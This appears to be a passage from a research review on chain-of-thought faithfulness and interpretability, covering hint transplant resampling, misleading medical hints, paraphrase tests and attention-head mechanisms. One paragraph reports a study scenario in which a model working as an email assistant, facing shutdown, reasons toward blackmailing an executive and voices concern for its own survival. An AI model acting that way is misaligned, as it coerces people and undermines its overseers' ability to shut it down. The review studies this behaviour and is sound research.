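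In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method they call transplant resampling. They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a larger relative of the DeepSeek model in the Einstein experiment. They gave it multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, sometimes with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The hinted answer was always wrong.

### How transplant resampling works

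The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each one, they picked by hand a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then followed these steps:

1. Cut the chain off after its first sentence.
2. Attach that sentence to the same question without the hint, as the start of the model's reasoning.
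3. Let the model continue from there 100 times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Do the same with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end of the chain.

The hint is no longer in the text, so it can affect the answer only through the sentences the model wrote while the hint was there. The hint corresponds to Einstein's name in the Lily test, and the transplanted reasoning corresponds to "he learned the theory of".

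The hinted answer became more common as the transplanted part grew longer. The increase was usually gradual, with no one sentence responsible for most of it. The model, now reading the question without the hint, didn't immediately backtrack from the reasoning either. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their account, the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check a step. The word "Wait", which often marks such a check, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. (If hinted chains were also shorter, that could account for part of the drop.)

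A rival explanation is that the model settles on the hinted answer at once and then invents reasons for it. Macar and colleagues accept that this happens to some extent, but they point to earlier research in which such hints left the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time. That also means the 40 questions are unusual. They show how a hint comes to affect the answer when it does, but not how often hints have an effect.

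### Would the curve have risen anyway?

Picking chains by their final answer could produce a rising curve even without a hint. Suppose a model with no hint answers B 20% of the time. Half of its chains have openings that lead to B 10% of the time, and the other half have openings that lead to B 30% of the time. Three-quarters of the chains that end in B have the second kind of opening. If a researcher transplants only the openings of the chains that end in B, the model will answer B 25% of the time on average. The curve has risen from 20% to 25%, and it will keep rising as the researcher transplants more of each chain, because these chains all end in B.

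A fair comparison therefore needs chains that were written without the hint and end in the same wrong answer. The difference between the two curves would be the hint's contribution. The published curves cover only chains written with the hint, so they show that the text can lead the model to the hinted answer, but not how much of the rise is due to the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates an indirect effect, the change in the answer when the prompt stays the same but reasoning written with a hint replaces reasoning written without one. Even reasoning that never mentioned the hint had a significant effect, making the hinted answer more likely and the others less likely. The size of this effect depended on the hint. Most of the hint's influence bypassed the written reasoning when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, but more of it went through the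 reasoning with a subtler hint that used black squares.

### False medical claims and bare assertions

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading hint on 8,627 medical questions. One was fabricated evidence, a false clinical claim that supports a wrong option, such as "Segment VIII is functionally integrated with the left hepatic ductal drainage system". The other was a bare assertion, such as "The correct answer is D". Each hint was a single sentence after the options.

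Three models gave the wrong option that the hint supported this often:

| Model | No hint | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

A bare assertion moved the models more than a claim with content, possibly because it names the option directly. A claim about the liver, for example, helps only a model that can work out which option it supports. In an exam question, "The correct answer is D" also looks rather like an answer key.

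The source of the hint affected the models' answers. GPT-5.4 chose the asserted option 71 percentage points more often than without a hint when the bare assertion came from a guideline or another authority, but only 4 points more often when it came from the patient. The option's letter appears in the prompt either way, so the tendency to repeat words from the context can't explain much of the effect. GPT-5.4 seems to treat the hint as testimony and to give far more weight to guidelines than to patients' guesses.

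For the transplants, Linzmayer and Elhadad used the DeepSeek model and 40 chains of thought, 20 for each kind of hint. Each chain ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, on a question where the hint had raised how often the model gave that answer by more than 20 points. In the part of the benchmark these chains came from, only 208 (12%) of this model's 1,779 chains that ended in a hinted answer didn't mention the hint. Because the chains were long, typically 77 sentences, the researchers cut them at every fourth sentence and sampled 30 answers at each cut.

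The transplant typically had to include 35% of the chain for the hinted answer to reach a probability of 50% when the hint was fabricated evidence, and 72% when it was a bare assertion. The researchers suggest that a false claim shapes the reasoning from early on, whereas a bare assertion acts closer to the conclusion. This is plausible because, unlike "The correct answer is D", a clinical claim gives the model something to reason about.

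However, they acknowledge that they had no matching chains written without a hint. Models may often commit to an answer late, in which case 72% might be normal for any chain and provide little evidence about bare assertions. The missing control matters less for the gap between the two kinds of hint, since both sets of chains were selected the same way. But the two sets came from different questions, and with 20 chains in each, the questions themselves could account for some of the gap.

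A second test used chains that had resisted the hint. The researchers attached them to the prompt with the hint still in it and measured how quickly the hinted answer became less likely. Its probability typically fell to 50% after 29% of the chain when the hint was fabricated evidence, and after 55% when it was a bare assertion. The order is the same as before, but the evidence for a difference is weaker (p = 0.046), and this test also had no hint-free chains.

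### When the reasoning already states the answer

A late rise may also occur because most chains of thought state their answer near the end. Once the transplanted text includes "so the answer must be D", the model can repeat that answer, whatever the earlier sentences contributed.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed how badly this can mislead researchers. A common way to find the important steps in a chain of thought is to put errors into one part of it and measure how far accuracy falls. Garcia did this with worked solutions to school maths problems, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Errors in the last third of the solution cut the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. These results seem to suggest that only the last steps matter.

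Garcia then removed only the final line, which gives the answer. Errors in the last third now lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76. The model had mostly been copying the final line, and the errors had changed the number in it.

Another test varied the reasoning and the final line separately. The same model's accuracy was:

| | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
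| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

A correct last line almost fully made up for bad reasoning, but correct reasoning often failed to overcome a wrong last line.

A related test gave models correct reasoning with a wrong last line. Two models with about 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer 98% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Size may not explain the whole decline, because the two larger models received a different and probably milder version of the wrong line. Still, the best current systems are probably much less prone to this error than the small models in these studies.

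Both transplant studies used the same 14-billion-parameter model, so stated answers could well have affected the later part of its curves. The risk is smaller than in Garcia's tests because a model given a transplanted chain can keep reasoning and reach a different answer, whereas Garcia's models read a finished solution and answered at once. A researcher could test for this effect by deleting every sentence that names an option before transplanting the rest. If the hinted answer still became more common, the influence would have to come from the remaining reasoning.

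### Arguments and wording

Even with that fixed, the transplant studies would test something different from the Einstein experiment. Einstein's name was good evidence for the right answer, whereas the professor's opinion is a misleading hint. Also, Huang and colleagues measured the log-odds of one token, while the transplant studies count the answers the model goes on to give.

The most important difference is that the chain of thought left after the hint is removed can contain real arguments for the hinted answer, whereas "He learned the theory of" contains no argument for relativity. Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, and the hint names Mercury when the right answer is Jupiter. The model might write, "Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun and moves the fastest." This is true, and a person who didn't know the answer might find it fairly persuasive. The hint has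 led the model to mention a fact that favours Mercury and perhaps to leave out how fast Jupiter spins.

If the hint is removed but the sentence stays, the sentence's meaning still gives the model a reason, though a poor one, to answer Mercury. The paraphrase "No planet orbits nearer the Sun or at a higher speed" would give it the same reason. The paraphrases in the Einstein experiment are meant to rule out effects of meaning like this one.

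The medical chains probably contain many arguments like this. A chain counted as not mentioning the fabricated evidence if it never stated or paraphrased the false claim, even if it contained conclusions drawn from that claim. Those conclusions would remain in the chain after the claim was deleted from the prompt.

Another part of *Thought Branches* shows a cue acting largely through what a model writes. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant whose résumé stayed the same while the name suggested a Black or white woman or man. The name affected which points the model raised, such as whether the applicant was overqualified. For Black women compared with white men, a statistical model attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions to differences in the sentences that appeared. (The link was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés, and this estimate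 rests on correlations, not on transplants.)

The transplant studies fill in only part of the no-hint row of the two-by-two grid. They compare the model's reasoning with no reasoning, which measures the effect of everything in the text, including its arguments. To isolate the effect of the wording, they would also need to transplant a paraphrase of each chain of reasoning and compare the results.

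### Rewording a whole chain of thought

In a 2023 experiment that did not involve removing a hint, Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the opening of chains of thought and found little effect on accuracy. They let the model write the end because the answer almost always appears there, so paraphrasing the whole chain would have given the model the answer.

The chains of reasoning averaged only four sentences, and the model hardly needed them on some tests. It scored 96% on the easiest set of science questions with or without written reasoning, so rewording the reasoning could hardly have mattered. Algebra problems were a better test, because reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

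Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes a test of much longer chains by a newer reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another Claude model paraphrased the chains, and a base model trained on the paraphrases did about as well on a set of mathematics problems as one trained on the originals. Paraphrasing the chains in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, gave slightly worse results. These tests suggest that the originals contained little useful information hidden in the choice of words. But a model trained on paraphrases can get used to them, which is easier than coping with a sudden change of wording partway through a problem.

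*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026) reports that paraphrasing part of a model's reasoning made its answers less accurate. The paraphrases tended to drop expressions of doubt, which often prompt a model to check its work. The study also describes the resulting reasoning as shorter, but its averages show the reasoning growing by 15% to 51% after paraphrasing, so the effect on length is unclear.

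This effect of wording differs from the one Huang and colleagues propose. "Wait" and "I'm not sure" don't favour any particular answer, but they make the model more likely to recheck its reasoning, which often helps. The same may be true of hints. A chain with fewer "Waits" leaves more weak arguments unchallenged, and those arguments stay in the text after a researcher deletes the hint.

Accuracy can stay stable even with an effect as large as LLaMA's average of 2.24 units, because an answer that starts near 99% can lose that much and still be by far the most likely. The same loss would matter far more on a question where two answers are close, but a test may contain few of those.

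A word in the middle of a chain also matters less than the final answer, because the model can make up for its absence. If a new phrase makes "relativity" less likely as the next word, the model might write "Einstein's work" instead and get to relativity two sentences later. Macar and colleagues saw ideas return like this in a fictional scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Some of the model's chains of thought lead to blackmail. The researchers deleted a sentence, let the model continue, and deleted the idea again if it came back. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, but plans for what to do were harder to remove.

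### Text the model would not have written

The same scenario gives a reason for caution about edited text in general. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. These sentences had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail, whether they were handwritten, came from different models or came from the same model in a different context. The researchers also had the model generate many next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

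The model's probabilities depend only on the text, not on who wrote it, so the difference must come from what the sentences say and how well they fit. In one example, the model had just speculated that the executive's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", applies directly to that idea. An inserted "But I'm not sure" could apply to anything, and the model is more likely to carry on as before.

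The pattern doesn't hold in mathematics problems, where the model carried on as before after 32% of resampled sentences but only 9% of handwritten ones. A general remark such as "let me check this" may be useful at almost any point in a calculation.

The blackmail result is another reason to distrust the Einstein experiment's reworded cues, which GPT-5.2 wrote without seeing the prompt. If text that fits poorly tends to have less influence, the paraphrase may do less to support "relativity" even where its meaning is right. Removing Einstein's name only partly solves this, because LLaMA's phrase is in its own style but was written for a different prompt. The transplant studies face the opposite risk of underestimating how much influence the reasoning had in its original place, because their chains fit the prompt with the hint better than the prompt without it.

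## What inside the model lets a cue act without the evidence?

Transplant experiments show that text can keep affecting an answer after the evidence is removed, but they don't show how. To find out, researchers measure and change individual parts of the network while it runs.

A language model keeps a vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add the result of a calculation on the current position's vector alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score for every possible next token.

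The vector is a sum, and converting it to raw scores is close to a simple multiplication, so the raw score of "relativity" is roughly a sum too, with one term for each head and each MLP. Direct logit attribution calculates these terms, such as how much a particular head added to the score of "relativity".

### Adding up the subject and the relation

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this technique on 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The subject here is the Colosseum and the relation is "is in the country of". They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B, a small base model, and split each head's contribution according to the words it came from. This gave three types of head:

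- Subject heads draw mostly on the subject and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads draw mostly on the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as "Italy", "Spain" and "Egypt".
- Mixed heads draw on both.

The MLPs at the final position behave much like relation heads. "Italy" gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation raise its score, even though few of the components could single it out alone. Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, excluding a few components that lowered it. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites additive mechanisms as part of the current account of how models recall facts.

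The subject and relation heads work largely independently. One subject head raised the score for "basketball" even when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues tested the relation heads by taking the outputs of the top five from a prompt about one athlete's sport and putting them into a prompt about another athlete's. On average the model did no worse, so these outputs hardly depended on who the athlete was.

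If the Einstein prompt works the same way, the heads that draw on "the theory of" should contribute about as much when the name is Lily. The table shows this with invented scores, assuming that Lily's name adds nothing:

| Source of the points | "relativity" | "physics" | "evolution" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Einstein" | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| "the theory of" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total with Einstein | 7 | 3 | 3 |
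| Total with Lily | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the reworded cue, "the principle of", adds 1 point to the scores of "relativity" and "evolution", while the original cue adds 3. Suppose also that e^score for all the other words in the vocabulary adds up to 400. With Einstein, "relativity" has a probability of 71% after the original cue and 26% after the reworded one. With Lily, the probabilities are 4.6% and 0.7%. The cue effect is 1.96 units of log-odds for both names, so all of it transfers from Einstein to Lily. An ideal predictor would give the same pattern if the evidence and cue were independent, but here the pattern comes from the way the network adds up the contributions of its parts.

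With Lily, "evolution" scores as high as "relativity", because the phrase suggests a theory but not which one. Real relation heads score candidates a little less evenly. After "has the capital city of", they gave some cities higher scores than others, and the differences stayed much the same whatever the country was. A head that draws on "theory" could likewise give "relativity" a small advantage over "evolution" in every prompt, which would be one way for a network to store a stock phrase.

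This is only a candidate explanation for transfer. Nobody has published a test of it on the prompts that Huang and colleagues used, and Chughtai and colleagues examined different models.

The account may also be too simple for models of LLaMA's size. In Pythia-6.9B, one head drew only on the relation words, but it still raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham because those words had already picked up information about the athlete. When the researchers blocked the relation words from attending to the name, the head raised the same sports for everyone. In the Einstein prompt, the vector at "theory" may also contain some information about Einstein. If so, deleting his name would remove that information too, and the phrase would have a smaller effect with Lily. LLaMA's averages show no such reduction, though the sample was too small to rule out a slight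 one.

### Later tests of the additive account

Removing the subject inside the network also shows what the relation contributes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) did this in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% with the subject in place. It fell to 12.3% when the researchers scrambled the subject with random noise, and to 8.7% when they replaced it with a fixed value chosen to do as little damage as possible. Much of the remaining probability presumably came from the relation, since a phrase like "is in the country of" has a limited number of likely answers.

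Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested whether contributions add up. They gave four models with seven or eight billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct answer depends on the year, which can affect the model's answer by two routes. The model can take the year into account when it processes Ronaldo's name, or the final position can attend to the year directly. They blocked one route, then the other, then both, and measured how strongly the models favoured the correct club over his club in a different year.

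If the routes' effects add, the gains from each route alone should sum to the gain from both together. In three models the sum was within 5% of the joint gain, and in the fourth, a DeepSeek model, it was 7% below it. This is good causal evidence that the effects of separate routes can add up inside a network. However, both routes in this test carry the same information, the year. In the Einstein case, the contributions of a name and a phrase would have to add up, and nobody has tested that in this way.

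Niwa and colleagues also found that changing the relation changed which heads drew on the subject, which fits the simple account less well. They picked the tenth of heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation, and removed what those heads took from it. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads that contributed similar amounts. "The theory of" could therefore both add points to "relativity" directly and change how other heads draw on "Einstein". Only the direct effect would remain in the Lily prompt. Chughtai and colleagues had looked for heads that change their attention to the subject in an interpretable way, and found only a handful, all related to countries.

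### Heads that favour words already in the prompt

Contextual entrainment, where words gain probability because they have already appeared, depends on a fairly small group of attention heads. To find them, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B a switch that sets its output to zero. There are too many combinations to test them all, so they trained the switches to increase the right answer's lead over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. The usual training methods need settings that can be adjusted gradually, so they used a smooth approximation of each switch. They left the model's own parameters unchanged.

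For questions about capital cities, the program chose 36 attention heads, or 3.5% of the model's total. Across 15 types of question, the share ranged from about 3% to just over 10%. Turning off the 36 heads undid most of the wrong city's rise in the ranking, moving it from an average of about 38th place to about 1,290th. Scores on arithmetic, spelling and translation dropped by no more than about 3 percentage points.

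The distracting sentence cut the right answer's lead over the wrong city from 10.76 points to 7.69. Switching off the 36 heads raised the lead to 13.20, which more than cancelled the distraction. The training program rewarded a bigger lead without any upper limit, so nothing kept the lead at its original value.

Each type of question produced a different set of heads, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the relation. Later studies found a core set of heads shared across relations. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched the same model using 19 types of relation. Turning off 80 heads that the searches repeatedly found more than offset the distraction, while turning off 80 that they rarely found offset only 8% of it. So two searches can return rather different lists even though most of the effect comes from heads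 that many searches find.

In their study of whole sentences, Liu and Chu looked for attention heads shared across relations. They trained a separate mask (a set of heads to turn off) for each of 16 relations and counted a head as shared if at least eight masks included it. The shared heads made up 2% to 4% of the total. Turning them off reduced the average gain in a repeated sentence's log-probability from 2.02 to 1.11. The separate masks reduced it to 0.05, but they also lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on questions with no added text, while turning off the shared heads lowered it by 2.3 points.

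Entrainment heads probably don't explain the Einstein result, because "relativity" isn't in the text for them to repeat. They are more relevant to transplanted reasoning that already names the hinted answer.

### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Extra words can also lower the score of the answer that the rest of the prompt supports. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in five base models with prompts such as "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is". The first sentence suggests no other capital, but in this example it lowered the raw score of "Berlin" by 1.1 points. Competition from "computers" can't explain the drop, because a rival word affects only the probability of "Berlin", not its raw score.

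The researchers looked for what they call intrusion heads, which are attention heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the right answer when that sentence was present. They then split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant sentence and the part that came from everything else.

The part of the heads' output that came from the irrelevant sentence raised the scores of related words, such as "computers", but barely changed the score of "Berlin". "Berlin" scored lower because the same heads now contributed less from the question itself. In GPT-2 XL, twenty intrusion heads together added 2.95 fewer points to the right answer's score, and only 0.04 of that drop came from the irrelevant sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the total drop from the twenty heads was only 0.06 points.

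Part of the reason may be that each head's attention weights add up to 1, so any attention to computers has to come from somewhere else. In GPT-2 XL, some of it came from the words of the question. But in Llama, nearly all of it came from the marker that opens every text, which has nothing to do with Germany. Lost attention to the question therefore can't fully explain the effect.

One result from Kukreja and colleagues looks a lot like transfer. Some heads copy words by following a pattern. If a text contains "green lamp" and later "green", for example, they raise the score of "lamp". The study removed the pattern but kept the copied word by replacing the first word of such pairs, as if "green lamp" had become "metal lamp". The copying heads typically kept between 7% and 26% of their contribution to the copied word, depending on the model. Heads chosen specifically for following such patterns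 kept almost nothing.

The study calls the replaced word a cue, but it uses "cue" to mean the start of a repeated pattern, not wording that suggests an answer. The word that gained stayed in the text throughout, so the remaining effect was a weak tendency to repeat it, which is closer to entrainment than to the Einstein result.

The copying heads also added some support for words related to the one they copied. For example, a head that copies "theory" might slightly support "relativity". But this extra support was small in all five models, and removing it barely changed the right answer's score.

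The researchers then tried to prevent the damage. In each of four models, they chose about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, excluding any that also helped the model find useful evidence. They stopped these heads from attending to the context when the model was about to produce its next token. They chose the heads using simple factual questions and blocked the same ones on four harder tests: two sets of maths problems, questions about Wikipedia articles and questions about medical research.

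Blocking these heads recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost when irrelevant text was added. With eight irrelevant paragraphs added to the Wikipedia questions, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 72% to 24%, and blocking the heads raised it to 58%. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also retrieve evidence, recovered only about 31% of the lost accuracy on average.

When the researchers added two irrelevant abstracts to the medical questions, blocking the heads did not improve accuracy in two of the three models that had lost it. The paper's appendix gives the average recovery on the medical test as 45%, but the overall average was calculated using 63%. Using 45% instead would make the overall average 52%.

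Blocking intrusion heads does little harm when the added text is useful. In a test with twenty heads per model, where the added sentence stated the answer, blocking them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by no more than 0.024, while blocking heads that retrieve evidence lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189. But when a prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, blocking the intrusion heads from all of it made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. Avoiding this would require first identifying the irrelevant text, which is often difficult.

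None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama 3.1 8B are among the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. Two random sets of those sizes would have no heads in common about half the time, so the lack of overlap shows only that the two groups are different. Of the 20 intrusion heads, 17 are in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

Intrusion better explains how a model loses a right answer than why it favours a particular other answer. In the Lily prompt, no name supports "relativity", so extra words have little support to weaken. Intrusion might matter more when Einstein is present, since an awkward paraphrase could reduce what his name contributes. The cue effect would then be larger with the evidence than without it, but the published averages do not suggest this.

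### Contribution and cause

Much of the evidence for the additive account comes from attribution, which measures how much a head adds to a word's score. It doesn't measure what the score would be if the head were removed, because later parts of the network may behave differently without it. They often compensate for the missing head, which researchers call the hydra effect, so removing a head can have less effect than its contribution suggests.

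Chughtai and colleagues avoided this problem by removing only what each group of heads adds directly to the final scores. For questions about countries, the typical probability of the right answer was about 60%. It fell to 17% without the subject heads' direct contribution and to less than 2% without the relation heads'. (These probabilities are converted from the paper's average penalties.) The relation matters a great deal, even though it doesn't identify the country. But this method is close to subtracting the points that attribution had already counted, so it doesn't show how the rest of the network would respond if the heads were removed entirely.

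Heads that contribute equally can also differ greatly in importance. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tested this on questions whose answers depend on one passage in a long text. Removing heads that drew their contribution from that passage made the models' answers much worse. Removing heads that contributed just as much, but from other parts of the text, did about as little harm as removing heads at random.

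Correlations between a neuron's activity and the model's answer can be just as misleading. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) looked for the neuron (one of the small units that make up an MLP) most responsible for an answer in each of five models. It ranked neurons by how much information their activity carried about the answer, and then by the effect of removing them. The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one model.

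Turning heads off or blocking their attention gives stronger evidence, because it changes what the model does. When Liu and Chu turned off the same number of randomly chosen heads, entrainment barely changed, so the reduction in entrainment came from the particular heads they had selected. The experiments on entrainment and intrusion heads therefore show that these heads help cause the effects in the models and prompts tested. The heads may also have other functions, and a different set might produce the same effects.

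For the Einstein prompts, the only evidence from inside the network is the integrated gradients calculation, a form of attribution. Huang and colleagues did not block the final position from attending to "theory" in the Lily prompt, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce the gap between the two cues.

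## Do models answer from evidence or from associations?

Measurements inside a network can show how a phrase adds to an answer's score, but a person using a model sees only the answer. Other researchers delete evidence from a prompt and check whether the model's answer changes.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of this test in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, using BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They gave it sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in" followed by a blank, then hid the name too, leaving only "was born in" with a blank on either side. For more than half of the 41 types of fact they covered, the answers BERT favoured without the names had a correlation above 0.6 with the answers it gave with the names included.

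In a new set of questions, no answer was more common than any other. The five most common right answers for each type of fact covered 48% of the questions in LAMA, the standard test, but only 8% of the new ones. But the five answers BERT gave most often covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and still covered 52% of the new ones, and its accuracy fell from 30% to 16%. BERT was also better at identifying where people had worked when the prompt used "was born in" rather than "used to work in" (40% against 11%), because its most likely completions of "was born in" were closer to the most common answers in the test.

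Cao and colleagues concluded that the wording of the question determines BERT's answers more than the facts do. Their correlation doesn't quite show this, because it compares how often each answer comes up across a set of questions. Suppose BERT gives "London" a probability of one third when the name is hidden, and answers "London" for a third of the people when the names are shown. These totals match, but the names could still determine which people BERT answers "London" for.

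Xu and colleagues measured how often BERT could answer correctly from a question's wording alone. The answer it favoured with the name hidden was correct for 5% to 16% of LAMA questions, depending on how the researchers had produced the wording, and for less than 2% of the balanced questions. With the names visible, BERT answered 37% to 49% of LAMA questions and 20% to 23% of the balanced questions correctly, so most of its correct answers depended on the name.

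They also tried to remove the influence of the wording by subtracting BERT's internal vector for the sentence with the name hidden from its vector for the full sentence. BERT had answered that Vladislav Tretiak, an ice hockey goaltender, played as a midfielder. After the subtraction, it answered "goaltender". BERT had stored something about Tretiak, but the usual ending of the sentence had outweighed it.

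### Recalling a fact or guessing from a name

Even an answer that depends on the name may be a guess rather than a recalled fact. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where the children's author was born, or it may be guessing from a Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) used invented people to distinguish recall from guessing. No model can have memorised the birthplace of someone who doesn't exist, so a confident answer must come from the name or the wording. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five phrasings of the question.

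They collected more than 8,000 such answers from Llama 2 7B, the first of the two models in the Einstein experiment. They also re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as recalled by GPT-2 XL. The model had probably relied on a shortcut, such as the sound of a name, for 510 of them, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that it had probably never memorised them.

Recalling and guessing also differed inside the networks. The middle-layer MLPs at the subject's position mattered most when a model recalled a fact, while late MLPs at the last word mattered more when it guessed.

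A stored fact is also a learned association, so the two differ in degree. A stored fact about Lindgren applies only to her and should lead to the same answer when the question is reworded, whereas a guess from her name would apply to anyone with a similar name. The guess is still reasonable, since most people with Swedish names were born in Sweden.

### Four ways an answer can survive

Suppose a passage states that Lindgren was born in Sweden, someone deletes that sentence, and the model still answers "Sweden". There are at least four possible reasons:

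- **Stored knowledge:** the model learned the fact in training.
- **An unnoticed clue:** another sentence mentions her childhood on a farm in Småland, a Swedish region.
- **A guess from the answer format:** the question has four options, and the other three are not countries.
- **An association:** her name sounds Swedish.

Each pair of explanations needs its own comparison:

| Explanations to separate | What to change | What still leads to "Sweden" |
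|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or clue | Give her an invented name throughout | The clue |
| Knowledge or format | Ask the question without options | Knowledge |
| Knowledge or association | Ask about an invented person with a Swedish name | The association |
| Clue or format | Show only the options | The format |
| Clue or association | Delete the whole passage but keep her name in the question | The association |
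| Format or association | Hide her name but keep the options | The format |

A single comparison rarely shows why a model gave an answer. If the model still answers "Sweden" after the experimenter deletes the whole passage, the clue can't explain that answer, but the other three explanations remain possible. Deleting text also shortens the prompt, so a careful experimenter runs a second test that deletes an equally long piece of irrelevant text instead.

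### Obscure facts and reversed results

Models lose most of their correct answers when the evidence is removed from questions about things they are unlikely to know. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, tested questions about Mexican financial regulation, such as deadlines and reporting thresholds. They first used AI agents to check whether the official text supplied with each question contained the answer, and it did for 98 questions. Ten models answered between 95 and 98 of these correctly with the text, and between 16 and 36 without it.

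The two conditions also used different instructions. The models had to answer when they had the text but could decline when they didn't, so some of the lost answers might be ones they could have given if required to answer. Hu and colleagues compared the two instructions on 56 other questions that had no supporting text. Eight of the ten models did about equally well with either instruction, and the other two scored 11 and 12.5 points higher when they had to answer. Those differences are small compared with the falls of 63 to 81 points when the text was removed.

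Models still answered some questions from memory. On nine questions where the supplied text lacked the answer, at least one model answered correctly, and in most of these cases the response included a note that the fact came from outside the documents.

Changing the evidence is a better test than deleting it, because memory and evidence then lead to different answers. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether 250 published cancer trials had met their main goal. Always answering "positive" would have been right for 58% of the trials.

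| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| The article's identification code only | 63–67% |
| Title and abstract with the main result reversed | 96–99%, scored against the reversed result |
| The reversed version plus the original code | 95–99%, scored against the reversed result |

The models nearly always followed the text, even when the code identified the real article. A model relying on its memory of the trials would have kept giving the original results. The title-only scores are harder to interpret, since some titles report the result and others may trigger recall of a famous trial.

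This is the clearest evidence that models can base their answers on the prompt. It is also an easy case, because an abstract usually states the result outright. A model might rely more on associations from training if it had to combine several weak pieces of evidence.

### Needed by logic and needed by the model

For questions that require several facts, *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a piece of evidence can be needed. The need is conceptual if the text no longer supports the answer without that piece. It is behavioural if a particular model answers correctly with the piece and incorrectly without it.

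Three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) answered questions from three standard sets of multi-step questions. When one required piece of evidence was deleted, the models lost only 17% to 27% of their correct answers. Deleting a similar amount of background text hardly changed accuracy, so the losses came from the missing evidence.

To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the questions. One example asks which museum displays a manuscript by Evan Hale's son. The names are invented, so a model can't remember the answer. But if the text mentions only one museum, the model can still guess it after the sentence about the son is gone. Tao and colleagues therefore added a complete path to a wrong answer, in which Hale's nephew wrote another manuscript and a different museum displays it. These are the averages for the same three models on 73 questions:

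| Version | Correct with all the evidence | Correct answers lost after a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 23% |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 93% | 58% |
| The same, plus one kind of wrong path | 88–90% | 85–87% |
| The same, plus both kinds | 83% | 91% |

The jump from 23% to 58% suggests that the model had relied on stored knowledge for many of the original answers. The new names may not explain the whole jump, though, because the researchers also split some facts into several pieces. The next jump suggests that many of the remaining answers were guesses from the rest of the text. However, a wrong path also gives the model a wrong answer to choose once the right path is broken, so part of that rise may show only how strongly that alternative attracted the model.

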